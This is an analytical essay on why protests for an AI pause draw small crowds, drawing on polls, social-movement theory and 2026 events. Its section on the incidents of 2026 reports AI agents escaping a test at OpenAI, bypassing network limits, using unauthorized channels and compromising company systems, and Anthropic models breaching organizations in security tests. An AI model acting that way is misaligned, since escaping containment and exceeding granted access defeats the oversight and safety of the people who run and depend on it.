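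Cygnal's figure is somewhat uncertain because Mills's article gives neither the wording of the question nor the number of respondents. In its August survey, described in *What Is a Populist?* (2026), Cygnal had named data centers as one of the forces shaping the electorate. But other pollsters have also found AI well behind the leading issues. When J.L. Partners asked voters to pick the issue that mattered, 33% chose the cost of living or the economy, and no other issue got more than 9%, according to Yeni Şafak's *Over a third of Trump's 2024 voters skipped midterms* (2026). AI could therefore have received more than 1%, but it was not a leading issue.

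Cygnal's respondents did care about AI, though. Asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on after the election, they put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Supporting a crackdown takes no effort because Congress would do the work, whereas marching takes an afternoon, and most people can spare only a few afternoons for politics. The question about the main reason for a vote is therefore a better guide to protest turnout than the one about crucial issues, though neither question was about protesting.

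### Which risks people take seriously

Pause campaigners talk mostly about losing control of AI and about human extinction. In October 2026, pollsters working for ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked Americans how likely various bad outcomes were. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) gives the share who saw a "high risk" of each:

- AI hacking secure computer systems: 73%
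- The loss of many jobs: 65%
- People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI: 62%
- Greater economic inequality: 54%
- Human extinction: 33%

The public thinks the danger that most concerns the organizers is the least likely of the five. Forty percent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24% of Republicans.

Extinction does not dominate American politics, as one might expect it to if the third of the country who told pollsters the risk is high all believed it. In September, at most 1.5% of Americans, even allowing for rounding, told Gallup that technology of any kind was the country's most important problem. Assuming that opinion changed little between the two polls, no more than one in 22 of those who see a high risk of extinction can have put it first. Some of the others may not have mentioned it because they think that extinction is decades away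 or that no government could prevent it. Others may have said "high risk" as casually as people agree with a pollster's statement. Both groups are unlikely to march, but campaigners could reach the first by persuading them that the danger is close and that a treaty would work.

Jobs look like a better subject for recruiting, but here too people expect more harm to the country than to themselves. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their own jobs obsolete. That share has risen seven points in a year, but it is less than half the share of adults who expect many jobs to be lost. ABC News found a similar split when it asked about AI more generally. While 57% said AI is bad for society, only 49% said it is bad for them personally, and 50% said it is good for them.

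In the same poll, 17% of respondents called AI "extremely" bad for society, and only 2% called it extremely good. If even a small part of that 17% would march when asked, the campaign has hardly begun to reach them.

### Whether low salience is a cause or an effect

Organizers can object that this explanation reverses cause and effect, and that AI ranks low partly because the protests are small. People rank issues partly by how often politicians, journalists and campaigners tell them that something is at stake and that they can change it. Nobody with a large following has campaigned for a pause in this way, which would help explain why few people have made it a priority.

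Polls show that the issues voters care about most can change quickly. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reports that the share of voters who called threats to democracy their top issue rose from 18% in June 2026 to 28% in July, while the share who named the economy fell from 38% to 27%. Pew's trends show that concern also varies with which party holds the presidency. In May 2024, with a Democrat in the White House, 35% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic called the federal deficit a very big problem. By April 2026, under a Republican president, 66% did, while the Republican figure had fallen from 71% to 62%. Both groups faced the same deficit, so a change in its size can't explain why their opinions moved in opposite directions.

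The 2026 campaigns over data centers are a closer parallel. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas, both Democrats, won after focusing their campaigns on data centers, and over half of voters nationally called the issue a major factor in their vote. The candidates' speeches may have made voters care more about the issue. But candidates also choose issues that voters already care about, and the exit polls can't distinguish between these explanations.

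The marches for a pause are too small to test the objection. Attendance has grown roughly tenfold since 2023, and Gallup's technology figure did not rise over the ten months to September 2026, but nobody would expect a few hundred marchers to change the priorities of a country of more than 300 million people. The objection would be easier to believe if AI got little attention, because protests could then supply it, but people already hear more about AI than about health care costs. Larger protests might add the sense that ordinary people can do something about AI.

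The influence probably runs both ways. Small marches get little coverage, so few people come to think a pause is worth marching for, and the next march stays small. Politicians have little reason to change this while they think voters care about other things. In a survey published in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6% of senior congressional staff members put AI or data centers among the three issues that would matter most to voters, while 93% listed inflation.

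Low salience could still explain much of the shortfall. If half a percent of the Bay Area's six million adults would name technology as the country's most important problem, that is 30,000 people. At the Dutch rate of one marcher for every eighteen sympathizers, about 1,700 of them would march in San Francisco. The same rate applied to everyone who thinks AI is moving too fast would give more than 200,000. The July 2026 march drew at most about 400, so counting only people who put the issue first removes most of the gap, but turnout was still only about a quarter of what the Dutch rate predicts. The real shortfall is probably larger, because the Dutch rate includes many people who opposed the missiles without caring much about them, and people who put an issue first should march more often. But not everyone who names technology wants a pause, which would make the shortfall smaller.

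Other causes draw large protests despite ranking just as low. Abortion also stood at 1% on Gallup's list in September 2026, yet its opponents' march in Washington draws tens of thousands of people every January. One percent of American adults is more than two and a half million people, enough for a large march if organizers can find them and get them to come.

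## The view that there are no victims and no disaster yet

People who march against abortion believe the deaths they oppose happen every day, while people who march for an AI pause want to prevent deaths that have not happened and may never happen. That difference may explain the small crowds better than any ranking of issues by importance. Nobody has lost a relative to human extinction, and nobody would be left to protest if it happened.

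Some campaigners seem to feel the difficulty of having no victims to point to. Chris, the marcher who twice admitted that his fear sounded like science fiction, walked among placards that read "AI is an extinction threat" and "Just don't build AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a person), according to Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026). A week earlier in San Francisco, Michaël Trazzi told the crowd that he wanted his niece Sophia to have a future, La Nación reported. He named someone who could be harmed, but nothing has happened to her yet.

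The argument depends on three claims. Large protests usually follow visible harm to particular people. Superintelligence has harmed nobody, because nobody has built it. The people today's AI has harmed want something other than a pause. If all three are true, campaigners can do little to draw large crowds until a disaster happens.

The evidence from disputes over AI fits the argument only loosely. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 cases in which people made demands of companies or governments over an AI system. Where the harm was immediate and people could trace it to a particular decision, institutions sometimes gave in quickly. In 2020 the British government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to set the grades. Students whose grades had fallen protested, and the government withdrew the algorithm within days.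 The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause did not bring about a pause. Pi and colleagues argue that it failed because the harms still lay in the future, which weakened the sense of urgency, and because the demand threatened the commercial direction of a whole industry.

Since the letter faced both obstacles at once, the comparison can't show how much the lack of victims mattered. It also concerns what people won, not how many marched. And some of the people in the study won before any harm had happened. Google employees ended the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, and residents of Indiana and Missouri blocked proposed data centers.

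### How a shock can start a movement

The political scientist Thomas Birkland developed the idea of a focusing event in *After Disaster* (1997). He defines it as a sudden, fairly rare event that harms a particular place or group of people, or reveals that greater harm to them is possible. Policymakers and the public learn about it at the same time, so the officials and companies who usually manage the issue cannot prepare their account first, and people who have been losing the argument for years get a hearing.

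Birkland studied oil spills, nuclear accidents, earthquakes and hurricanes. Congress had been arguing for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989. It passed a law the next year. Earthquakes and hurricanes led to much less public conflict. Few citizens' groups had formed around those hazards, and the discussion stayed mostly among specialists.

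Edward Walsh made a similar argument in 1981, that an accident can set off protest by giving people a new grievance. Many sociologists at the time thought people always have grievances, so they explained the timing of protest by money and organization instead. Before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a small anti-nuclear group near the plant had trouble interesting the neighbors. Afterward, new groups formed in several nearby communities, and people who had never been activists joined them. Walsh called what had happened to these residents a "suddenly imposed grievance".

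Less than six weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, at least 65,000 people marched against nuclear power in Washington. The accident had killed no one, which suggests that an AI disaster could also lead to large protests without any deaths. But it had frightened a great many people into leaving their homes, and the public already had some idea of what to fear. Opponents of nuclear power had held rallies of thousands at a reactor site in New Hampshire the year before, and *The China Syndrome*, a Hollywood film about a reactor accident, had opened twelve days before the accident.

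People have also marched in large numbers against harms that had not happened. In 1983, about half a million people demonstrated in the Netherlands to prevent a nuclear war. They could point to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and to a planned missile site in their own country. It probably helps bring people out if they have seen a smaller version of the harm they fear, and opponents of superintelligence have no comparable disaster to point to.

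AI might never cause a disaster sudden enough to be a focusing event. Some researchers expect people to lose control gradually, as companies and governments hand one decision after another to AI and human workers and voters matter less each year. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks these forecasts leave out conflict by showing societies sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that people act on their interpretation of events, so the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause a social upheaval. He supports this with historical analogies, which he offers only as a guide to recurring patterns. If he is right, campaigners could win support before a disaster happens, but they would have to persuade people that one is coming.

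### Experiments with named victims

Psychologists have tested whether people respond more to one named person than to a statistic. The best-known experiments are in *Sympathy and callousness* (2007), by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic. Participants earned five dollars for filling in an unrelated survey and then received a letter inviting them to give some of it to Save the Children. Some letters described Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali. Others gave figures for the millions of people short of food in several African countries.

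People who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, and people who read the figures gave $1.17. The researchers told other participants beforehand that people tend to give more to a named victim than to a statistical one. Among these participants, gifts to Rokia averaged only $1.36, while gifts in response to the figures hardly changed. In a later experiment, a letter with both Rokia's story and the figures raised $1.43 on average, compared with $2.38 for the story alone.

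A campaigner might conclude that pause groups should find a Rokia and stop talking about eight billion people. Later research makes that advice look weak. In 2016, Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results from experiments of this kind and found an average correlation of 0.05 between seeing an identified victim and helping. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in helping that the victim's identity accounts for:

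0.05² = 0.0025, or a quarter of one percent

The effect was stronger when the victim was a single child in poverty, shown in a photograph, who bore no responsibility for the situation.

Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman then repeated two of the 2007 experiments with about 1,000 people, after publishing their analysis plan, and reported the results in 2023. Their estimate of the share of variation explained was zero to three decimal places, with a 95% confidence interval reaching up to 0.3%. They also reanalyzed Lee and Feeley's data and found signs that journals had published the successful experiments and left out the failures. One weakness of the replication is that participants said what they would give but gave no money. The interval also barely includes the effect size that Lee and Feeley found, so both results can be right if the effect exists and is tiny.

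These findings may not apply well to marching. A person in these experiments sits alone, has just received some cash, and can help by handing part of it back. A marcher gives up an afternoon, usually goes with friends, and helps only if thousands of others do the same and a government then changes its policy. Sympathy may be enough to prompt a two-dollar gift, but protest seems to depend more on anger. The experiments also don't test what happens when millions of people hear the same story and talk about it.

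That last omission could make the experiments' results far too pessimistic. Polls suggest that between 15 and 26 million Americans joined the protests after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020. But an identifiable victim is not enough to produce a large protest. Police in the United States kill roughly a thousand people a year, and few of these deaths lead to a large march, even though many of the dead have names, photographs and grieving families.

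Even an effect as large as the original result would not close the gap in turnout. If a named victim raised protest attendance by as much as Rokia's story raised donations, a factor of about 2.4, the London march of February 2026 would have grown from 300 people to about 725, still a tiny fraction of the turnout the Dutch rate implies.

### What the families of chatbot victims asked for

AI already has identifiable victims. Pi and colleagues' cases include a woman in Detroit who was eight months pregnant when police falsely accused her after a faulty facial recognition match. Halting the training of more capable models would not have helped her. Teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots have come closest to being the kind of victims whose stories move the public.

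Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of talking to invented characters on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October, seeking damages and changes to protect other children. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. They sought damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to verify users' ages, give parents controls, end conversations about self-harm and submit to regular outside audits.

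The families have won a lot. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. That autumn OpenAI introduced parental controls, California passed a law on companion chatbots, and Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations. Pi and colleagues point out that Character.AI did this under pressure from regulators and the press, before any individual lawsuit was resolved. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' cases on undisclosed terms.

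None of these demands was for a pause. The families blamed the design of products already on sale and sought changes to them. A court can order a company to pay damages and change a chatbot, but it has no obvious way to stop every laboratory in the world from training new models. A pause on training would leave those products on sale, so a parent who wants to protect other children this year has little reason to put a pause first.

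But the families are closer to the pause campaign than their lawsuits make them look. In September 2025 Adam's father, Matthew Raine, told a Senate hearing that OpenAI should withdraw GPT-4o, the model his son had used, if it could not guarantee that ChatGPT was safe. The family's complaint also alleged that OpenAI had cut short its safety tests of that model to beat a Google launch. Pause campaigners blame the race between companies for similar shortcuts on safety. A parent who believes the allegation could well come to support a pause, but would have to care about other models and about dangers unrelated to their child's death.

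The crowds so far give little sign that existing harms bring out more people than extinction does. Pull the Plug, which campaigns on existing harms, supplied only about half of the London march in February 2026, but it was much younger than PauseAI UK and had had less time to recruit. The group's own march on 5 December, two weeks after PauseAI UK's, will be a better comparison. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* mentions misinformation, surveillance, data centers and the copying of artists' work, but not extinction. If several thousand people come, the view that a pause lacks victims will look much stronger.

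### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke out of a test at OpenAI. According to Yeni Şafak, they bypassed restrictions on their network access, communicated through unauthorized channels, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

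Anthropic then disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's July report, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. By mid-September OpenAI had disclosed six cases of what it called "unexpected or concerning" model behavior, Africanews reports, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, was warning publicly that AI could kill everyone.

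The July break-in meets about half of Birkland's definition. It was sudden and unusual, and it suggested that worse could happen. But the public learned about it gradually. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and the detailed reports came out in late August, so the companies had weeks to explain it. The harm also fell on computer systems. People living near OpenAI's offices would have noticed nothing, whereas families near Three Mile Island had to decide whether to evacuate.

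The attack happened to begin on the day of the July march to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, before anyone outside could have known, so that march was the last one before the shock. After the shock, KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) counted about two dozen people outside an OpenAI office on 20 October. Elbadil's *احتجاجات في نيويورك وسان فرانسيسكو تزامناً مع طرح أنثروبيك المالي الضخم* (2026) reported about 30 protesters in New York and three times as many in San Francisco at Anthropic's stock listing on 19 November. Anews reported "hundreds" at the London march on 21 November, while a correspondent for TASS, the Russian state news agency, counted about 1,000 at what was apparently the same event, as reported in Подмосковье сегодня's *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу». У резиденции премьера Британии прошел митинг против ИИ*.

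| Kind of protest | Before the break-in became public | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday marches in San Francisco | Nearly 200 (March); 200 to 400 (July) | About 150 (14 November) |
| Weekday protests in San Francisco | No count | About two dozen (17 September and 20 October); 90 to over 100 (19 November) |
| Saturday marches in London | About 300 at the peak (February) | "Hundreds" to about 1,000 (21 November) |

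Turnout in San Francisco was lower after the incidents than before them. It was probably higher in London, but crowds there were growing anyway. Joseph Miller's growth rate implied a London turnout of about 700 without any incident. The highest count is only about 40% above that, and that difference is well within the error of such counts.

The San Francisco figures are hard to compare because so much else changed. The October protest was part of a walkout in fifty American cities and campuses organized by Irreplaceable, which climate activists, civil rights leaders and labor unions had founded only in August. The 14 November march was one of about twenty that day. If the roughly eighteen cities without a count averaged 20 people each, about 600 people marched in all, more than any count of the July march.

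The demands changed as well, from promises by company heads in July to action by Congress in October and a treaty with China in November. In July, evenings were long, students were on vacation, and a wave of layoffs at San Francisco technology companies was on many marchers' minds, according to rf-news. By autumn, many people who might have marched were busy with the midterm elections. Any of these differences could have hidden a moderate rise in the number of people willing to protest, but they are less likely to have hidden a jump like the one that followed Three Mile Island.

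The news did make people more willing to do something easier than marching. Foot (2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*) reported on 18 September that tens of thousands of people had signed up with PauseAI UK within days, after stories about rogue agents and warnings that AI could wipe out humanity by 2030. Miller told him that only he and the organizer had attended the first protest in 2023. Miller dated the change to the previous week, when Coxon spoke out. The break-in had been public for almost two months by then. Hearing from a frightened insider may have led more people to sign up than the break-in itself did, but the two effects are hard to separate because the break-in gave people a reason to believe him.

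"Tens of thousands" of new sign-ups means at least 20,000. Even if everyone at the November march had been a new sign-up, which is certainly false, at most one in twenty of the sign-ups came by the highest crowd count, and at most one in 67 if the crowd was 300. Many lived too far from London, and the newspaper does not explain what signing up involved. Still, these people had contacted the campaign, and after the first shock most of them did not march.

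The events of 2026 are a fair test of whether alarming news about AI is enough to produce mass protest, and so far it has not been. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen after an accident that killed people or forced them out of their homes. Supporters of the disaster explanation can reasonably reply that nobody has yet had a grievance imposed on them.

### Protest without a disaster, and disaster without protest

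Europeans turned against genetically modified crops even though nobody could show that the crops had made anyone ill. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece. British supermarkets removed genetically modified ingredients from their products, several governments banned crops that the European Union had approved, and the EU then approved no new ones for years. This contradicts the view that a shock has to come first.

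One reply is that opponents of genetically modified food gained support from a disaster it did not cause. In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with mad cow disease, after years of official assurances that beef was safe. The following February, the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep became news. Neither event involved modified soybeans, but both made it easier to believe that scientists and regulators were careless with nature and food. The deaths of teenagers could similarly raise concern about superintelligence, if people came to see them as evidence that AI companies release things they do not understand.

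The crop campaign is also a poor guide to turnout. Its activists pulled up plants, occupied the offices of the seed company Monsanto dressed as superheroes, and put pressure on shops, but marches of tens of thousands are hard to find. People can turn against a technology, and governments can restrict it, without a disaster or large crowds. That is encouraging for pause campaigners, but it doesn't settle whether it takes a disaster to draw large crowds.

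The stronger objection is that the same disaster can lead to mass protests in one country and almost none in another. In an online debate about whether PauseAI's small protests were worthwhile, one participant cited the March 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. The participant argued that mass protests followed in Germany, which had a strong environmental movement, while almost nothing happened elsewhere.

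This is right about Germany. Two weeks after the Fukushima accident began, more than 200,000 people demonstrated in four German cities, and many of them belonged to a movement that had held very large protests the year before. "Almost nothing" is an exaggeration, because Italians voted overwhelmingly against nuclear power in June 2011. Japan also had large protests eventually, including a Tokyo rally of at least 75,000 people in July 2012, sixteen months after the accident. By that measure, four months is a short time to judge the effect of the Hugging Face break-in.

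Ruud Koopmans and Jan Willem Duyvendak made the comparison more carefully in 1995, using the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant. The fallout crossed most of Western Europe, so if sudden grievances caused protest, protest should have risen wherever the fallout went. It rose in West Germany, where tens of thousands of people gathered at the sites of nuclear projects within weeks. There was hardly any reaction in France, although it depended more on nuclear power than any of its neighbors. Koopmans and Duyvendak concluded that the size of the danger explained little. It mattered more whether opponents had managed to define nuclear power as a problem and whether the political situation gave them a chance of success.

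Their conclusion is a serious problem for the strong version of the disaster explanation, in which campaigners lack only a shock. It is much less of a problem for a weaker version, in which a shock is necessary but works only where people are ready for it. German protest rose after Chernobyl and again after Fukushima, and comparing countries after the same accident can't show what the German movement would have done without an accident.

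The French case also shows how much the public's reaction to a disaster depends on what people are told. French officials played down the Chernobyl fallout in the first days, and many people believed that it had barely reached the country. A company that lost control of its own AI system would be well placed to do the same, at least until someone outside could check. The Dutch government had been preparing to approve new reactors but postponed the decision after Chernobyl. Opponents of nuclear power there had plenty of public sympathy but no longer had a plan to protest against.

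## The view that campaigns lack a clear wrongdoer and a winnable demand

On this view, people who sympathize with pause campaigns stay home because few people get angry at a race between companies, and because they can't picture an official or executive who would give in. A third of Americans tell pollsters that the risk of extinction from AI is high, and campaigners can describe the danger, but they have trouble saying who is doing wrong and who could put it right. They may lack a concrete target like the planned reactors that Dutch opponents of nuclear power marched against until the government postponed them.

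### What a frame needs

Sociologists call a movement's account of a problem a frame. In *Talking Politics*, the sociologist William Gamson (1992) looked for three components in the frames that support collective action. Injustice is moral anger at people who bear some responsibility for a harm. Agency is the belief that "we" can change things by acting together. Identity is the sense of who "we" are, usually in opposition to a "they" with different interests or values. Gamson thought that without an opponent, a protest's target was likely to remain an abstraction, like hunger or war.

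Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, divide the same work into three tasks: saying what is wrong and who or what is to blame, proposing a remedy, and giving people a reason to act. The studies they reviewed did not support Gamson's claim that every movement frames its issue as an injustice, since religious and self-help movements often do not. But injustice frames appeared in nearly all movements for political or economic change, and the pause campaign is that kind of movement.

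The signs and speeches that Financial Express and Enikos reported from the 2026 marches in San Francisco covered all of these parts, some better than others.

| What the frame needs | What marchers wrote, chanted or said | What is harder to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Someone to blame | "Survival over profits"; expletives aimed at Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Something either man could clearly have done differently on his own |
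| A remedy | "Pause AI"; a treaty between the United States and China | A single body that could grant it |
| A reason to act, and hope that it will work | "We are in an emergency"; "AI is not inevitable"; "It's not too late to regulate" | A past success to point to |
| A "we" and a "they" | "In a race off a cliff no one wins" | Opponents who would survive the cliff |

Nobody has shown that filling the gaps in the right-hand column would bring out more people. Polletta and Chen (2011) report that clear, focused and coherent frames are more likely to persuade people to join a cause. But Benford (1997), who helped build the theory, complained that researchers had done too few systematic studies of framing. Three years later, he and Snow still began most of their predictions about successful frames with "hypothetically", and they knew of few studies of frames that had failed. A sociologist who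 studies only movements that took off will find persuasive frames in all of them, and will miss any campaigns that had equally good frames but failed to draw a crowd.

### Blaming people who say they agree

At the July march, the crowd chanted against Altman and Amodei, and Michaël Trazzi then explained why neither man could do what the marchers wanted. "The problem is they can't stop the race, unless other people stop," he said. That is a fair summary of the argument for a conditional pause, but it also excuses the two executives by blaming the race and treating them as trapped in it.

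The fear of extinction makes an opponent even harder to identify. In most disputes that lead to protest, someone gains from the harm and someone else suffers it. Trazzi told the November rally that companies might build an AI able to kill everyone there. Such an AI would kill the companies' owners too. "Survival over profits" still gives protesters an opponent by accusing the owners of taking that risk for money.

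The executives have also adopted much of the marchers' language. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei. There were soon more than 1,200. They urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The blogger thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that slowing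 down as models grow more powerful was "in everyone's interest".

Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he called for outside evaluators in the laboratories, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Altman said he agreed.

This could easily weaken a protest, because it is hard to stay furious with someone who has signed a letter expressing your fear. The letter also shifts the blame to Washington, where President Trump has resisted a slowdown, so the companies can present themselves as the ones acting responsibly. A worried person may reasonably conclude that people with far more influence than a few hundred marchers are already working on the problem. Amodei shares the campaigners' worry but has distanced himself from their style. In his January essay, which SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes, he wrote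 that the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 often used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", and that the world was considerably closer to real danger than it had been in 2023.

Organizers can answer that AI executives' own statements support their case. Benford and Snow point out that people believe a frame more readily when they trust the person presenting it, which is why peace groups in the 1980s put retired admirals and former defense officials on their platforms. Pause campaigners can quote the heads of the companies they are protesting against. The gap between the executives' words and their conduct is also a grievance. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the signatories of the July letter as wanting the means to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary". Meanwhile, their employers went on training. The AI Daily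 Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the criticisms that followed, including that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could in theory stop itself.

The companies have since shown that they can stop, at least briefly. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its models took unauthorized actions in security tests, and OpenAI paused some training for two weeks (Nolan, 2026). Neither waited for a rival to promise to pause too. The marchers want much more than a few weeks' pause, but these pauses weaken the excuse that companies can't stop.

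Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September fits Gamson's description of an injustice better than anything on the July signs. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", an accusation that includes people who choose to act, a harm, and victims who did not consent. Lichtenberg (2026) observes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had given much the same warning before, but it had not spread as far. PauseAI UK gained its tens of thousands of sign-ups in the days around Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. Yet very few people joined the San Francisco march five days after the essay. The march was on a weekday, so the low turnout proves little, but if the executives' agreement had made many people angry enough to march, some sign of that anger should have appeared that week.

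The most direct evidence comes from focus groups that Engagious, an American research firm, held with liberal and conservative men and women in July and August 2026. Participants used dials to register their reactions as they listened to a script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to fear a catastrophe, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August the researchers replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, and both liberals and conservatives became much readier to believe in the danger. The August script also admitted that the subject sounded like Hollywood, so the story may not explain the whole change, and the findings give no numbers. They suggest that the executives' warnings help to persuade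 only part of the public.

A month after the break-in became public, most of the August participants had not previously heard of it. The lack of large protests in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence that alarming news fails to bring people out.

Many people would accept AI companies as the wrongdoer. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports on a June 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. In the survey, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. The documents for Anthropic's stock listing may have added to activists' distrust. Head Topics' *Manifestations Stop The AI Race* reports that the company acknowledged extreme risks from AI in those documents, which strengthened the marchers' view that companies alone cannot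 guarantee public safety.

Naming a villain also has drawbacks. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that PauseAI and Stop AI faced questions about an April 2026 attack on Altman's home. Any group that builds its appeal on anger at named people will have to answer for what strangers do to them, and some sympathizers will keep their distance.

A movement can also grow very large without agreeing on whom to blame. Benford found that American peace groups in the 1980s quarreled bitterly over the cause of the nuclear threat. Some blamed the defense industry or capitalism, while others blamed runaway technology, moral decline, the United States or the Soviet Union. Yet as many as a million people rallied for disarmament in New York in June 1982. Confusion over blame probably keeps some people away from pause protests, but it cannot explain why the crowds stay in the hundreds.

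### A demand that nobody can grant alone

A pause needs the agreement of several companies, and probably of two rival governments. Axios compares the laboratories' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. In that game, each company ranks the possible outcomes like this:

race while rivals pause > everyone pauses > everyone races > pause while rivals race

Racing is then the better choice for each company whatever the others do, even though all of them would prefer everyone pausing to everyone racing. A company would do best by promising to pause and then cheating, so promises mean little unless an outsider can detect cheating and punish it.

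But if the executives mean what they say about the danger, they should prefer a general pause to any other outcome. None would then want to cheat, and each would need only good evidence that the others had stopped. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and it is much easier to solve.

Stop the AI Race designed its original demand for executives who see things this way. No chief executive could grant a pause, but any of them could promise one on condition that the others did the same, and would not have to act on the promise until they had. Trazzi told Campbell in March that once everyone had agreed to the conditional pause, he thought "we can enforce this". He hoped this winnable demand would lead to an enforced pause, which was not yet winnable.

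The novelist Robin Sloan joined a Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco because the demand was specific and "could conceivably be met", and he writes that he would have skipped a march against AI in general. He is only one marcher, and as a writer he may care more than most people about how a demand is worded. Still, his account is evidence against the claim that the campaign had no winnable demand, at least before it turned to governments.

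In November the marchers demanded a treaty modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years, had based a draft agreement on the same treaty in May. A marcher in San Francisco could not vote for or against Xi Jinping and had only a remote influence on Trump.

Campaigns make this harder demand because of China. Trump has argued that slowing down would give China an advantage, and a pause that bound only the United States would look to many voters like surrender. AP-NORC's September poll suggests that this worry is widespread but not dominant. Slightly less than half of Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to compete with China on AI, far fewer than said so about keeping AI under human control. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated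 Press that she did not see why Americans had to do something just because the Chinese were doing it (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times).

Campaigners therefore face a trade-off. Washington could halt American training by itself, but the China argument is strongest against that demand. A treaty would answer the argument, but nobody in the country can grant one alone. The Engagious groups suggest that the treaty is the more persuasive demand. Some conservative men there worried that nothing would hold China back if the United States regulated itself, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. It is less clear whether they would march for one, since people may support a treaty partly because they think it will never happen.

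Campaigns have succeeded more often when a single office could meet their demand, as when the British government withdrew its grading algorithm within days. The Engagious participants liked several measures of this kind, including government testing of AI systems, mandatory reports of dangerous incidents and a way to shut systems off in a crisis. They supported these measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, and conservatives preferred them to "more regulation" in general. Congress could pass them all without China's agreement. But none of them is a pause, and few people protest to demand measures like incident reporting.

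In September, Stop the AI Race marchers asked San Francisco's City Hall to declare a state of emergency over AI. The demand was winnable because local officials could have met it, but doing so would not have stopped any training runs, and few people came. Welborn (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, shared a commentary on the conservative site HotAir that mocked the march and suggested its custom T-shirts and careful messaging meant it was not a real grassroots effort.

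The American nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s suggests that people will protest without a demand that one office can grant. The campaign wanted both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. No president could deliver that alone, and opponents said the Soviet Union would come out ahead, as opponents of an AI pause now say of China. The freeze was nevertheless a central demand behind the huge New York rally. Its organizers had put the freeze to votes in Vermont town meetings and state referendums, so supporters kept winning something while the treaty stayed out of reach. Pause campaigners could copy this more deliberately than they did at City Hall, with votes that thousands of people could take part in.

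### "It's going to evolve"

Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, has a direct grievance against AI. He told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, and that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 around the clock. But he said he had no way of controlling any of this: "It's going to evolve."

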